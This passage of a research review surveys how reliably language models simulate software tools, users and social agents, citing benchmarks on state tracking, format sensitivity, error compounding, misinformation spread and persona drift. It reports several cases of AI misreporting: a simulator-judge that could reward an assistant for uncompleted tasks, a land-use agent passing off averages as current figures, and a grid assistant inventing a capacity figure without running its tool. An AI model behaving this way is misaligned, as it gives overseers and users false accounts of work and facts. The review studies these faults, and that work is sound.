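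Liu, Hui and colleagues tested this skill on 400 tool calls in 167 small systems, such as a fund manager's records and a login service. Each prompt contained the complete stored data, the call, and the code that handles it. Running the code gave the correct result, so no judge model was needed. The model's message had to match the real one exactly, and the changes it listed had to turn the old data into exactly the new data.

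The table gives the share of calls after which the stored data were right, except in the column for messages.

| Model | No change | 1–2 changes | 3–6 changes | 7–12 changes | All calls | All calls, reasoning on | Message right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 46% | 17.0% | 24% | 42.3% | 43.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 40% | 17.5% | 26% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 48% | 17.5% | 18% | 42.0% | 43.0% | 74.0% |
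| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 50% | 16.0% | 22% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 44% | 14.0% | 28% | 41.0% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 40% | 12.0% | 16% | 37.8% | 39.8% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 22% | 8.5% | 4% | 32.5% | 39.0% | 72.5% |
| Specially trained 4B model | 99% | 58% | 23.5% | 12% | 45.3% | – | 79.5% |

The total scores make the models look better than they are, because a quarter of the calls change nothing and a program that always predicted "no change" would score 25%. The seven large models got between 36% and 72% of calls with a single change right, but none got more than 4% right on calls with five changes. Results on a larger set of 1,300 calls were similar.

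Calls with more than six changes were often easier than calls with five, because many of them repeat one simple change. For example, blocking ten consecutive days in a calendar counts as ten changes, but a model only has to continue a list of dates.

Letting the models write out their reasoning first raised DeepSeek's score by 6.5 points and the others' by two points or less. Claude and MiniMax had low message scores mostly because of formatting. Claude tended to return the bare text "Security not found" where the real program wraps it in a structured record.

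Other errors contradict the prompt. One call submitted three wildlife sightings to a database. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for invalid latitudes, including 38.75, a valid latitude that the code allows. DeepSeek rejected the same sightings as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. DeepSeek also refused to complete a task because it was "already completed", while the data in its prompt listed the task as in progress. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model relied on how task-management software usually behaves. If so, knowledge from training overrode the document here too, even though the document was a program.

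### Values that nobody could know

The scoring is also unfair in that it requires some values that can't be worked out from the ferry company's code, such as the time of the cancellation, which depends on when the program runs. Liu and colleagues report that such values, including automatically generated record numbers, appear in 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes.

But they did not cause all of those failures. In a call to the login service with five changes, Qwen3.5 identified all five and was wrong only about the clock, by 34 seconds. The other six models also got at least one ordinary value wrong, so they would have failed even with the right time.

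In the published counts, GPT-5.4 got 48 of the 250 calls with three or more changes right, or 19%. About 57 of its 202 failures involved a value of this kind. Excluding all 57 gives a rough upper limit of 25% (48 of 193). The same calculation raises DeepSeek's score from about 8% to 10%, so most of the errors are real.

The exact position of the sudden drop in accuracy, which the paper calls the "state-change cliff", is less certain. Both of the five-change calls that the paper examines closely include an unknowable value. In the second, GPT-5.4 worked out every ordinary value correctly and failed only on a generated record number. Liu and colleagues don't break the 23% to 28% down by number of changes, so such values could explain much of the near-zero accuracy at five changes. They also don't give a share for calls with one or two changes, although completing a task stores the time, which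 the model can't know. Scoring any plausible time or record number as correct would settle where the drop occurs.

### Giving the model more to work from

As a remedy, *EnvSimBench* puts the current data and the code in the prompt at every step, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct the situation from the conversation. This is sensible, but every model in the benchmark had that information, so the results don't measure how much it helps. The benchmark also tests each call separately, starting from correct data. In a real run, the model's output becomes the data for the next call, so mistakes would build up.

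Liu and colleagues then trained a small model with four billion parameters on 6,230 examples from other systems. It beat the best large model by three percentage points (12 calls out of 400), but scored only 2% on calls with five changes. A version trained only on calls that change something had slightly better data accuracy overall, but never returned the right message for a call that failed or changed nothing.

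In a program that generates training environments, the small model produced 204 usable environments, compared with 191 from the original set of large models, and the researchers estimate that it cut the cost by over 90%. They acknowledge that the quality filter may have favoured the small model because the filter resembles its training data.

A builder who has the code can run it, so language models are most useful as stand-ins for software when no code exists. In that case, they have less information than in this benchmark.

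### Training on invented records

Li, Inan and colleagues worked under those conditions and got better results than *EnvSimBench* would suggest. Their simulator has no customer database. When an assistant looked up a customer who was missing from the example conversation, the simulator's reasoning was that the fields could "be filled with plausible data", and it returned an invented address, date of birth and credit card. Like the invented events in a wargame, these details are unsupported but not false, and they are harmful only if a later reply contradicts them.

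The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on conversations that language models had written in full, including the tools' replies. They tested it on τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench in which real programs run the tools. The model's average score on airline and retail tasks rose from 23.8 to 49.3. Training on only the roughly 5,000 original conversations gave 35.7, so the simulated conversations contributed to the gain. One plausible explanation is that the assistant was learning procedure, such as looking up an order before cancelling it, which it could learn as well from an invented address as from a real one.

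A further stage of reinforcement learning raised the score to 51.0. In this stage one model, o4-mini, both simulated the tools and judged whether the assistant had succeeded. It could report that a ticket was cancelled, fail to track the refund, and then treat its own report as proof of success. The assistant would then be rewarded for a task it had not completed, and the transcript would look correct. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but the gain on an outside benchmark suggests that it did not ruin the training.

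It could happen often, though. For Gemini, DeepSeek, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, the published rates in *EnvSimBench* imply that at least 61% of the wrong results after three or more changes came with exactly the right message. Claude's badly formatted messages may be safer in this respect, because a monitoring program can detect that something is wrong.

### Whether existing checks find the faults

Several groups have published scores for the quality of simulated users. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested these scores by planting faults in simulated users. They replayed real sessions in which people had worked with AI assistants on things such as websites, games and documents, with a simulated user in the person's place. Each session had a normal replay and other replays that each contained one of ten faults. The faults included favouring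 a particular assistant, approving broken work, stopping early and pursuing a different goal. A set of scores counted as detecting a fault if at least one score in the set dropped reliably.

Two existing sets, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, detected six of the ten faults, and a third, VISTA, detected five. The index from the study with 451 people detected none. None of the four detected favouritism, although it changed the assistants' scores and ranking.

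Some scores gave entirely wrong results when simulated users approved broken work. The best of VISTA's scores almost always rated groups of users with this fault above groups without it. This may be because a user who approves everything rarely contradicts its profile.

The fault also occurs when nobody introduces it deliberately. In one session, the simulated user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One assistant made both image files, while another supplied only text to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so its feedback gave no reason to prefer the assistant that had made the images.

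The researchers' own set of scores detected all ten faults, but they chose the faults and designed the scores, and a set with many scores has many chances to register a drop. Detection also relies on comparing each faulty replay with its normal counterpart, which a developer with a single batch of conversations doesn't have. Without that comparison, their best score for individual conversations did poorly. A threshold strict enough to let through only 5% of the faulty replays kept 10% of the normal ones.

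Two faults can also hide each other. The simulated users' sessions normally ran longer than real people's, so cutting them short made the simulated users look more human and improved some of the researchers' scores.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator from SimulatorArena produced the ranking of nine assistants closest to the one they had derived from real users' reactions, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 means the same order). Others were better at resembling users as a group or at preserving each person's goals and requirements. A developer who mainly wants to know which assistant is better should therefore check the ranking directly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest running all the tasks with simulated users, repeating a smaller mix of easy and hard ones with people, and reporting whether the order of the assistants stays the same.

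## Experiments that change the wording or lengthen the run

If a builder turns the Harbour Party's manifesto from sentences into bullet points, the agent should still promise 40,000 homes. If the builder edits the number, as in the earlier tests with altered documents, the agent's answer should change to match. Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026), in *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*, call this selective robustness, meaning that the agent ignores a change of format but responds to a change of fact. Both tests are needed, because an agent that never changes its answer passes the first without using the document.

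In the earlier examples, results shifted when researchers swapped the model that played a customer or repeated the labelling of the Flemish coalition talks. The experiments in this section make smaller changes, sometimes only to the layout of a few lines.

### One persona in three formats

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds, and the researchers ran each condition 30 times.

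Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play and adjusts to gain an advantage. The researchers wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. For GPT-5.2, cooperation was 76 percentage points lower with bullets than with prose. For DeepSeek V3.2, the difference was about 1 point.

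*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger companion study, reports the changes for both alternative formats. With the prose format, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time.

| Model | Change in cooperation, prose to bullets | Prose to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
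| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

DeepSeek is therefore slightly less steady than the 1-point figure suggests. The three texts also differ slightly in content. The bullets and the table include a separate instruction to stay strategic and competitive, which appears only in passing in the prose version. This could explain Gemini's results, since both formats lowered its cooperation equally. It can't explain much of GPT-5.2's behaviour, since that model cooperated about 97% of the time with the table.

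Testing one agent alone would not have predicted these results. When GPT-5.2 played against four simple programs, such as one that copies the opponent's last move, the average gap between prose and bullets was 27 points. It grew to 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, probably because each defection enters both agents' records and provokes another. But the gap between prose and table shrank from 59 points against the programs to 1 point between agents.

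### Clusters in a simulated social network

In the second simulation, 100 agents discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Each agent has a short biography and a fixed opinion, sees recent posts from its neighbours, and can post, repost, reply or stay silent. After 15 rounds, the researchers measure how far the agents have formed an echo chamber, partly by the share of reposts and replies that go to agents with the same opinion.

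Some changes ought to affect that share. When the researchers rewired the network so that neighbours agreed slightly more often from the start, it rose from 46% to 54%. This limits the claim that an echo chamber forms to certain networks, which is an ordinary scientific finding. Rewriting the agents' profiles from bullets to prose ought to change nothing. In the larger study, it lowered the share by 5.1 points with GPT-5.2 and raised it by 7.2 points with DeepSeek V4 Flash. (The bullets give each opinion as a number from −2 to 2 with a key, and the prose puts it in words, so this is not purely a change of layout.)

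The two papers also disagree about which settings matter for GPT-5.2. In the first, showing agents up to ten posts instead of five significantly strengthened the clustering, while making agents more active had no significant effect. In the second, of these two settings, only the activity level mattered. The papers' different statistical tests don't fully explain the disagreement, because the estimated effect of the longer feed also fell from 0.030 to 0.001 on the same clustering scale. This suggests that robustness tests need to be repeated as much as the simulations do.

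Ye and colleagues argue that the amount of testing should match the claim:

- A simulation that only suggests hypotheses needs modest evidence that its result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model.
- A claim about why something happens also needs tests that vary the personas, memory and rules of interaction.
- A claim about what a policy would do needs the most, because readers may take the simulated effect for a prediction.

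The requirement is stricter for open-ended simulations and when the stakes are high. Researchers should decide before the test which results would uphold the claim, then report it as robust, limited to certain conditions, dependent on the implementation, or inconclusive. In these terms, the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably is dependent on the implementation.

One objection is that testing every choice on several models costs too much for a small laboratory. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers can test the choices most relevant to their claim and list the rest as untested. That seems reasonable, although the table shows how easily a test on one model could miss the problem.

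### Context tied to the decision

People often suggest that agents react to formatting because they have too little context, and that richer context would make their behaviour more stable. Greiche and colleagues tested this with an agent that manages emergency supplies for Hospital A. The agent must decide whether to transfer a batch to Hospital B or retain it, without knowing what the other manager will do. The payoffs are the same as in the game above.

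The experiment has two worlds. In one, a shared regional arrangement covers supplies for both hospitals, and in the other each hospital has its own local arrangement. The researchers predicted more transfers in the regional world. They then varied the added context in five ways:

- nothing extra
- irrelevant details about the office, such as its inventory system
- social background unrelated to the decision, such as the manager's two assistants
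- a description of the supply procedure and how it covers the decision
- the same facts, with following the procedure stated as a duty of the role

They wrote each version as prose, bullets, a table and reworded prose, and gave every combination ten times to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, for 800 calls in all. With $p_{w,f}$ as the probability of a transfer in world $w$ and format $f$, the two measures are

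$$\text{format sensitivity} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{w}\sum_{f \neq \text{prose}} \left|p_{w,f} - p_{w,\text{prose}}\right|$$

$$\text{response to the facts} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{f}\left(p_{\text{regional},f} - p_{\text{local},f}\right)$$

A good agent scores low on the first measure and clearly above zero on the second. The table gives both scores in percentage points.

| Added context | Sol: sensitivity | Sol: response | Terra: sensitivity | Terra: response |
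|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 33.9 | 19.8 | 38.6 |
| Irrelevant details | 14.2 | 6.7 | 15.4 | 23.7 |
| Social background | 27.9 | 51.1 | 30.6 | −2.1 |
| Procedure described | 3.7 | 85.9 | 13.2 | 57.2 |
| Procedure as a duty | 3.9 | 92.0 | 15.0 | 77.1 |

Adding irrelevant details made Sol seem more consistent, but only because it kept the supplies most of the time in both worlds. A test that varied only the formatting would have counted this as an improvement. When the added context was relevant to the decision, Sol distinguished the two worlds in every format.

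Terra failed completely in one format, which its average sensitivity of 15.0 in the last row does not show. In the local world, with the procedure stated as a duty, Terra's probability of a transfer was at most 0.9% with prose, bullets or a table, but 89.9% with the reworded prose. The rewording mainly reorders clauses, so that the sentence about the duty begins with the decision and ends with the procedure. No independent readers checked that the versions mean the same, but it is hard to find a difference that would justify reversing the decision.

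Greiche and colleagues acknowledge that the versions describing the procedure also give more detail about whether the arrangement is regional or local. This confound means the agents may have responded because the prompt emphasized that fact more, not because it connected the fact to the decision. The study is also a pilot with one scenario and two models from the same family. A strong response may be unrealistic, since real managers might be only moderately more willing to transfer supplies under a regional arrangement.

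### Unstable behaviour without a false statement

Instability is a separate fault from hallucination. Every reply in the hospital experiment was supposed to be a single word, TRANSFER or RETAIN, which cannot be false or unsupported. The Prisoner's Dilemma agents could also switch from cooperating to defecting without stating anything false, because either choice can be a sincere attempt to maximise long-term payoff. A checker that looks for unsupported statements will therefore miss an agent that gives too little weight to the facts in its document, or one whose actions depend on the layout.

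A stable answer can also be unfounded. For example, the Harbour Party's agent might say in every format and every run that the housing programme will cost €400 million, even though this figure has no basis in the manifesto. Averaging over many runs would remove some random variation but would not correct this error.

### How errors add up

Most simulations run for many steps. If an agent has a 2% chance of an error at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of 50 steps without an error is

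$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

so about 64% of runs contain at least one error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how long a run can be. With accuracy $p$ per step, the share of error-free runs falls to $s$ after

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. At 98% accuracy, fewer than half of runs are still free of error at step 35. At 99% this happens at step 69, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the usable length.

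The calculation assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. If each step also had a 20% chance of correcting an existing error, 64% of runs would still contain an error at some point, but only about 9% would be wrong at step 50.

Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more mistakes.

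This kind of spread does not change the 36% share of error-free runs, which depends only on the error rate before the first mistake, but it makes the other runs worse. If the rate rises from 2% to 10% after the first error, the average number of errors in 50 steps rises from 1 to about 2.5.

Larger models had the same weakness, but models that write out their reasoning first mostly did not, so it may be less serious in current systems. The weakness also depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter stayed reliable in the same family of models that had failed to keep a running total. The model wrote the counter down and read it back at every step, and only had to add one. A builder can instead have an ordinary program keep the totals.

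### One agent's statement as another's evidence

In a simulation with several agents, an invented figure can spread. Suppose the Harbour Party's agent makes up a cost of €400 million for the housing programme and tells a journalist's agent. The journalist's agent puts the figure in an article, and a rival party's agent attacks it. When someone next asks about costs, the search step finds three mentions of the figure in the shared record, all of which trace back to the Harbour Party's agent.

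Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this process like an infection. If $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ relies on a false claim in round $t$, then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where the product covers the agents whose messages agent $i$ reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already relied on the claim and still does, and the second is the chance that it newly picks the claim up. $\beta$ is the chance that one message passes the claim on, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops it.

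The researchers fitted the model to groups of agents with different communication patterns. $\beta$ ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, and $\delta$ never exceeded 0.025. Even at the lowest $\beta$, an agent that reads three colleagues who repeat the claim has a 75% chance ($1 - 0.63^3$) of adopting it in the next round. These values measure how a claim spreads once it exists, not how often agents invent one.

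Sources that copied one another should count as a single source. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that agents relying only on a shared memory almost always repeated a false belief that nothing in the memory contradicted. Voting and judge models let false claims into the memory when the claims had been reworded or attributed to an authority. Only a rule based on the type of source kept false beliefs rare while still letting the agents answer.

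Other agents can also correct a mistake. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions on subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and later models revised the earlier answers. In chains of three, the average hallucination score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 to 0.272. As individual claims passed from one model to the next, 54.6% of the transitions were corrections or weakenings and 7.3% made a false claim worse. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because the later models deleted or spoiled correct material.

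The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The last answers may therefore have had lower (better) scores because Llama wrote them, rather than because two other models had gone before it. Running the same models in a different order would separate the two explanations.

The subject matter probably explains some of the difference between these studies. A model can correct a false claim about photosynthesis from what it learned in training, but it learned nothing there about an invented party's budget. Only checking the manifesto can show that a budget figure has no source, so the program should search the manifesto again before each reply.

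### Personas that fade

Over a long conversation, an agent can also lose the character its document describes. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each. Some agents had personas with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. The agents' descriptions of themselves stayed stable throughout, but observers' ratings showed that the persona tended to become less visible in their behaviour as the conversation went on. An agent can answer questions about itself from the persona in its prompt, so a builder who checks only those answers will probably miss the change.

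*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews possible causes of drift. Earlier researchers found significant drift within eight rounds and suggested that the original instructions have less influence as the conversation grows. Training that rewards agreeable replies may add to the effect.

The other speaker can also affect whether an agent stays in its role. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents, mostly about commercial transactions. In up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the subject, an agent abandoned its role and mirrored its partner. A customer agent, for example, might start trying to sell the hotel room. The problem appeared as conversations passed about seven turns. Reasoning models did this in 32.8% of conversations, and more reasoning effort did not lower that rate. Requiring structured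 replies at certain points reduced the rate to 9%.

Structure seems to help with fading personas too. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) reports that scripting the conversation around explicit, task-relevant prompts removed up to 97% of the drift that observers noticed. This approach suits a survey or a fixed interview better than an open negotiation. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning also helped models keep to a persona in long dialogues, whereas models trained to imitate examples tended to drift.

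Drift can also bring a simulated speaker closer to its persona. *Point of Order* (2025), a study of simulated civic meetings, measured how well a classifier could attribute early and late turns to the right speaker. Fine-tuning reduced the average change from 0.128 to 0.080. The fine-tuned models' later turns were often easier to attribute than their early ones, perhaps because the growing transcript increasingly resembled the meetings in their training data.

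## Reports from builders and reviews of the field

Most experiments look for faults the researchers already suspect. Builders' reports also describe faults that turned up unexpectedly, while someone was modelling a budget dispute or planning an evacuation. In one land-use simulation, an agent reported that 13.44% of the land was protected, a figure that came from its data, when the correct figure was 25.14%.

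### Wrong averages in a land-use simulation

*InsNet-CRAFTY v1.0* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) simulated European land policy from 2016 to 2076. An ordinary program, CRAFTY, modelled how farmers and other land users compete for land. Seven language-model agents played a high-level body similar to the European Commission, an agricultural institution, an environmental institution, two lobbyists, a researcher and a legal adviser. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B alternated in generating the agents' text. Every ten years, the high-level body read the others' reports, set targets for meat production and protected land, and divided the budget.

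The legal adviser drew on EU policy documents. The researcher received CRAFTY's output as a data file, with step-by-step instructions for analysing it. The two institutions also had data from CRAFTY, but no such instructions.

In the simulation, protected areas covered 25.14% of the land by 2076, against a target of 30.17%. The environmental institution reported the current figures to the high-level body as 13.44% and 17.40%, but these were averages of the two series over time. This made the gap appear to be about 4 percentage points instead of about 5. A checker that only tested whether 13.44% could be derived from the data would have missed the error. The research team found it by manually reading nearly 20,000 words of the agents' output.

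They also found that in 2066 the researcher agent ran out of its allotted steps and produced no analysis. The environmental lobbyist said it had no information but still made general arguments for conservation. The high-level body took account of all six other agents only in 2036 and 2056. At other times it left out the legal adviser, the researcher or both.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the network stayed believable despite these errors. None of the errors stopped the simulation, and the high-level body changed its budgets gradually, which limited the influence of any single report. The wrong averages still pointed towards protecting more land.

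Almost any error can pass as believable, though, because real institutions also ignore reports and rely on old figures. The errors seem to have affected the main result, in which the environmental institution had a growing surplus while the agricultural one ran short of money. The paper attributes the imbalance to misleading reports from the environmental institution and the researcher that linked larger budget surpluses to more protected land. Rerunning the simulation with corrected reports would show how much of the imbalance remained.

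*Exploring the opportunities and challenges of using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with a single policymaker, found errors in reasoning as well as in reporting. GPT-4 agents set a tax on meat to hold production at its starting level. Their prompts listed past tax changes and how far production had been from the target. During development, the agent kept trying to match supply to demand instead, so the researchers removed the demand figures from the prompt. The agent still appeared to confuse the two goals in one decision.

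One version had to give its decision before its reasons. It wrote that "a moderate tax decrease could be one approach", then raised the tax by two levels and argued that this would drive out inefficient producers. A version that had to reason first acted more consistently, but it also made mistakes. At one point it attributed the growing oversupply to its own tax increases, then raised the tax again. The researchers found this by closely reading five of that agent's decisions. They note that this becomes impractical with thousands of agents.

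### A skipped tool in a power-grid assistant

A reliable source does not help if the model answers without consulting it. Shamseldein (2026), in *Grid-Mind*, describes an example from an assistant that checks whether a new power station or large consumer can connect to an electricity grid. The assistant does not play a person, but the same fault could occur in any agent that decides when to search its documents.

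Grid-Mind is supposed to take its numbers from engineering software. A tool finds the largest load that one point on the grid can take by repeatedly testing the middle of a range and discarding half, which narrows 500 megawatts (MW) to less than 1 MW in nine rounds. When asked for the limit at one point on a standard test grid, DeepSeek-R1 skipped the tool and answered about 127 MW, while the verified limit was 3.9 MW.

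Shamseldein added three safeguards:

- The prompt forbids specific figures for parts of the grid unless a tool supplied them or they are well-known standards.
- A program recognises questions about capacity and runs the tool without leaving the choice to the model.
- Another program scans replies for patterns such as a number followed by "MW", and adds a warning if no suitable tool has run.

The last safeguard checks whether a tool ran during that turn but not where each number came from, so a reply can pass with an invented figure alongside a real one.

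To test the two programs, Shamseldein switched them off and asked DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 eight capacity questions each. Both models used the tool every time, and the scanner found no invented figures, so the test could not show that the programs prevent fabrication. It also does not show that the fault is rare. A model that skipped the tool 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of using it on all eight questions, since $0.69^8 \approx 0.05$.

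A safeguard against missing information had a clearer effect. Fifteen of the test requests lacked the location, the size or the type of connection, and the original version handled only two of them correctly. After Shamseldein added a program that asks the user for missing details, the assistant handled all 15 correctly. But it now sometimes asks for confirmation it does not need. Mostly for this reason, it chose the right action for only 62.5% of complete requests to connect a load and 75% of those to connect a generator.

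The assistant also described stored results from earlier in the same conversation as "historical studies", which made a single calculation look like independent confirmation. Shamseldein now labels stored results as coming from the current session.

### What emergency planners could use

Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, worked for 16 months with five members of a university's emergency team. Their first simulation had 100 agents playing students who received a lockdown announcement and discussed it online. The planners were worried about misinformation but doubted that this simulation could help, because much of the real discussion would take place in private channels, leaving them nothing to compare the simulated discussion with.

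The project then moved on to simulating an evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, an event the team could observe. A simple version with 500 agents was useful mainly because the planners could see what was wrong with it. For example, all the agents moved at the same speed, which prompted one planner to ask about people with disabilities. Such details had rarely come up in interviews.

The next version had 3,000 agents and the stadium's real layout. The planners used recordings of it to train volunteers before the 2025 ceremony. The researchers then attended the ceremony and found that more than half the crowd were family and friends. The worst congestion was near the family seats, where students went to find their relatives, but the simulation had no family members in it. The planners had found a use for a model that left out most of the crowd, so its use in training was not evidence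 that it was accurate. The recordings may still have been good training material, since they showed how people collide on the way to distant exits.

The final version had about 13,000 agents, including families. GPT-4.1 made their decisions and wrote their messages, while ordinary rules controlled how they moved. The planners thought the simulated routine departure matched their experience, including the roughly 20 minutes it took. This was a fairly easy test, easier than predicting the next year's ceremony, because the researchers had rebuilt the model after watching the same event.

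Once they had this baseline, the planners were willing to explore emergencies. In a severe-weather scenario, opening an extra exit in the north-west corner cut the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%, while moving the volunteers made little difference. The university began reviewing whether the exit was feasible. It also adopted two other proposals, to train volunteers to direct distant groups as well as nearby ones and to use different procedures for different kinds of emergency.

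Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the changes make anyone safer, and that a routine departure does not show how people behave when afraid. They also leave a comparison with conventional crowd models to future work. The exit result may depend mostly on the stadium's layout, in which case a simpler model could have produced it.

They expect the approach to work best when people can regularly observe normal conditions, users have the power to change something, and the results concern practical matters such as staffing. Managing hospital beds or disrupted trains might qualify. National security strategy and online misinformation mostly would not, because they often lack a stable baseline and no single team controls the important decisions.

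### Errors that nobody noticed

Case reports show that a fault can occur, but not how often it does. Nobody knows how many capacity questions DeepSeek-R1 had answered properly before it gave 127 MW. The reports also cover only the errors that someone noticed, and a wrong figure that looks reasonable is easy to miss.

Two independent readers can give a rough idea of how many errors remain. If the first finds $n_1$ errors, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, then the estimated total is

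$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one reader finds 12 errors in a transcript and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 20, of which the readers have found 16. The method assumes that all errors are equally easy to spot. Both readers are likely to miss well-disguised errors, so the true number is probably higher.

For large simulations, Zeng and colleagues recommend logging errors automatically and reporting their rate. They suggest that a 5% error rate among 1,000 agents might be tolerable if it doesn't affect the overall pattern. That condition may be hard to meet when all the agents run on the same model, because their errors may skew in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

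Using another model as the reader is cheaper, but it may be unreliable. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to sort claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness. The categories were meant to separate claims that a true-or-false test would not, such as unsupported claims, partly inaccurate ones and reasonable inferences. The systems chose the right category between 48% and 54% of the time.

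The systems scored near 50%, far better than the roughly 17% expected from guessing among six equally common categories. Some of their mistakes may have been between similar categories, so the score doesn't mean that they accepted half of the false claims. But a checker for a simulated party has to make the same distinctions, so the RAND result strengthens the case for having experts review a sample of the labels in the Flemish coalition study. Abdurahaman and colleagues also tried having AI systems write the test claims, but had to correct the output substantially. They recommend testing newer reasoning models, which may do better.

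### How simulation studies check themselves

Researchers had trouble validating simulated societies long before language models. In a traditional agent-based model, each simulated individual follows a few programmed rules, and the researcher watches what the group does. A famous example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) recounts the objections that modellers often chose the rules by intuition, that other researchers could almost never reproduce the results, and that some findings turned out to be software bugs.

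Larooij and Törnberg systematically reviewed studies that simulate people with language models, which seem to answer the old complaint that simulated people are too simple. They examined what each study simulates, how it validates its results, and whether that validation meets a minimum standard for the study's stated purpose. They found that many studies rely on face validity, meaning that the output looks right to whoever reads it. Others compare outcomes with real data in ways that do little to test the process that produced those outcomes.

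The second problem is that an agent-based model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it is the one at work in the real world. Suppose simulated voters form the same opinion clusters as real ones. The real voters may have moved to be near people they agreed with, while the simulated ones copied their neighbours. In that case, a policy that discourages copying would work only in the simulation.

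Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make validation even harder. Researchers can change a rule in a traditional model and see the effect, but they can rarely tell why a large neural network gave a particular answer. The network's training data may also include the relevant social science, so agents that reproduce a well-known effect may be repeating published findings, as the digital twins in an earlier study probably did with a famous experiment. Agents can also behave erratically in situations unlike anything in the training data.

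In the land-use simulation study, researchers read all the text and reported errors that a quicker check would have missed. But they judged the network's overall behaviour by whether it was believable, and they had no record of a real institution facing the same choices to compare it with.

### The dispute over simulation as a research method

This work is worth continuing even if today's simulations are inaccurate, because the alternatives also have serious gaps. Nobody can stage a real bomb threat at a graduation ceremony to see what happens, and one of the university's planners complained that their usual exercises assume a "blank human" who behaves like everyone else. A lobbyist's argument or a misunderstood announcement is hard to represent in a conventional model.

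Many of the faults can also be reduced. Asking for reasons before a decision made the meat-tax agent more consistent, a simple program stopped Grid-Mind from acting on incomplete requests, and using long interviews made simulated individuals more like the real people. Larooij and Törnberg criticise the field but still call it a promising area for methodological innovation. A simulation that suggests ideas for people to check can be worthwhile even if many of the ideas are wrong.

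Sceptics object that convincing role play is poor evidence of a faithful simulation. Zeng and colleagues point out that language models learn to produce text that fits its context. Such text can be coherent without containing sound reasoning, and evaluators who think of the agents as people may not notice. Li and colleagues saw a related problem with the planners. When the simulated stadium lacked important details, the agents' realistic conversation made it harder to judge which results were usable.

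Zeng, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models*, cite experiments in which models with personas passed a Turing test, where a judge talks to a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Passing shows that a model can be mistaken for a human, but not that it would divide a budget as a particular agriculture ministry would.

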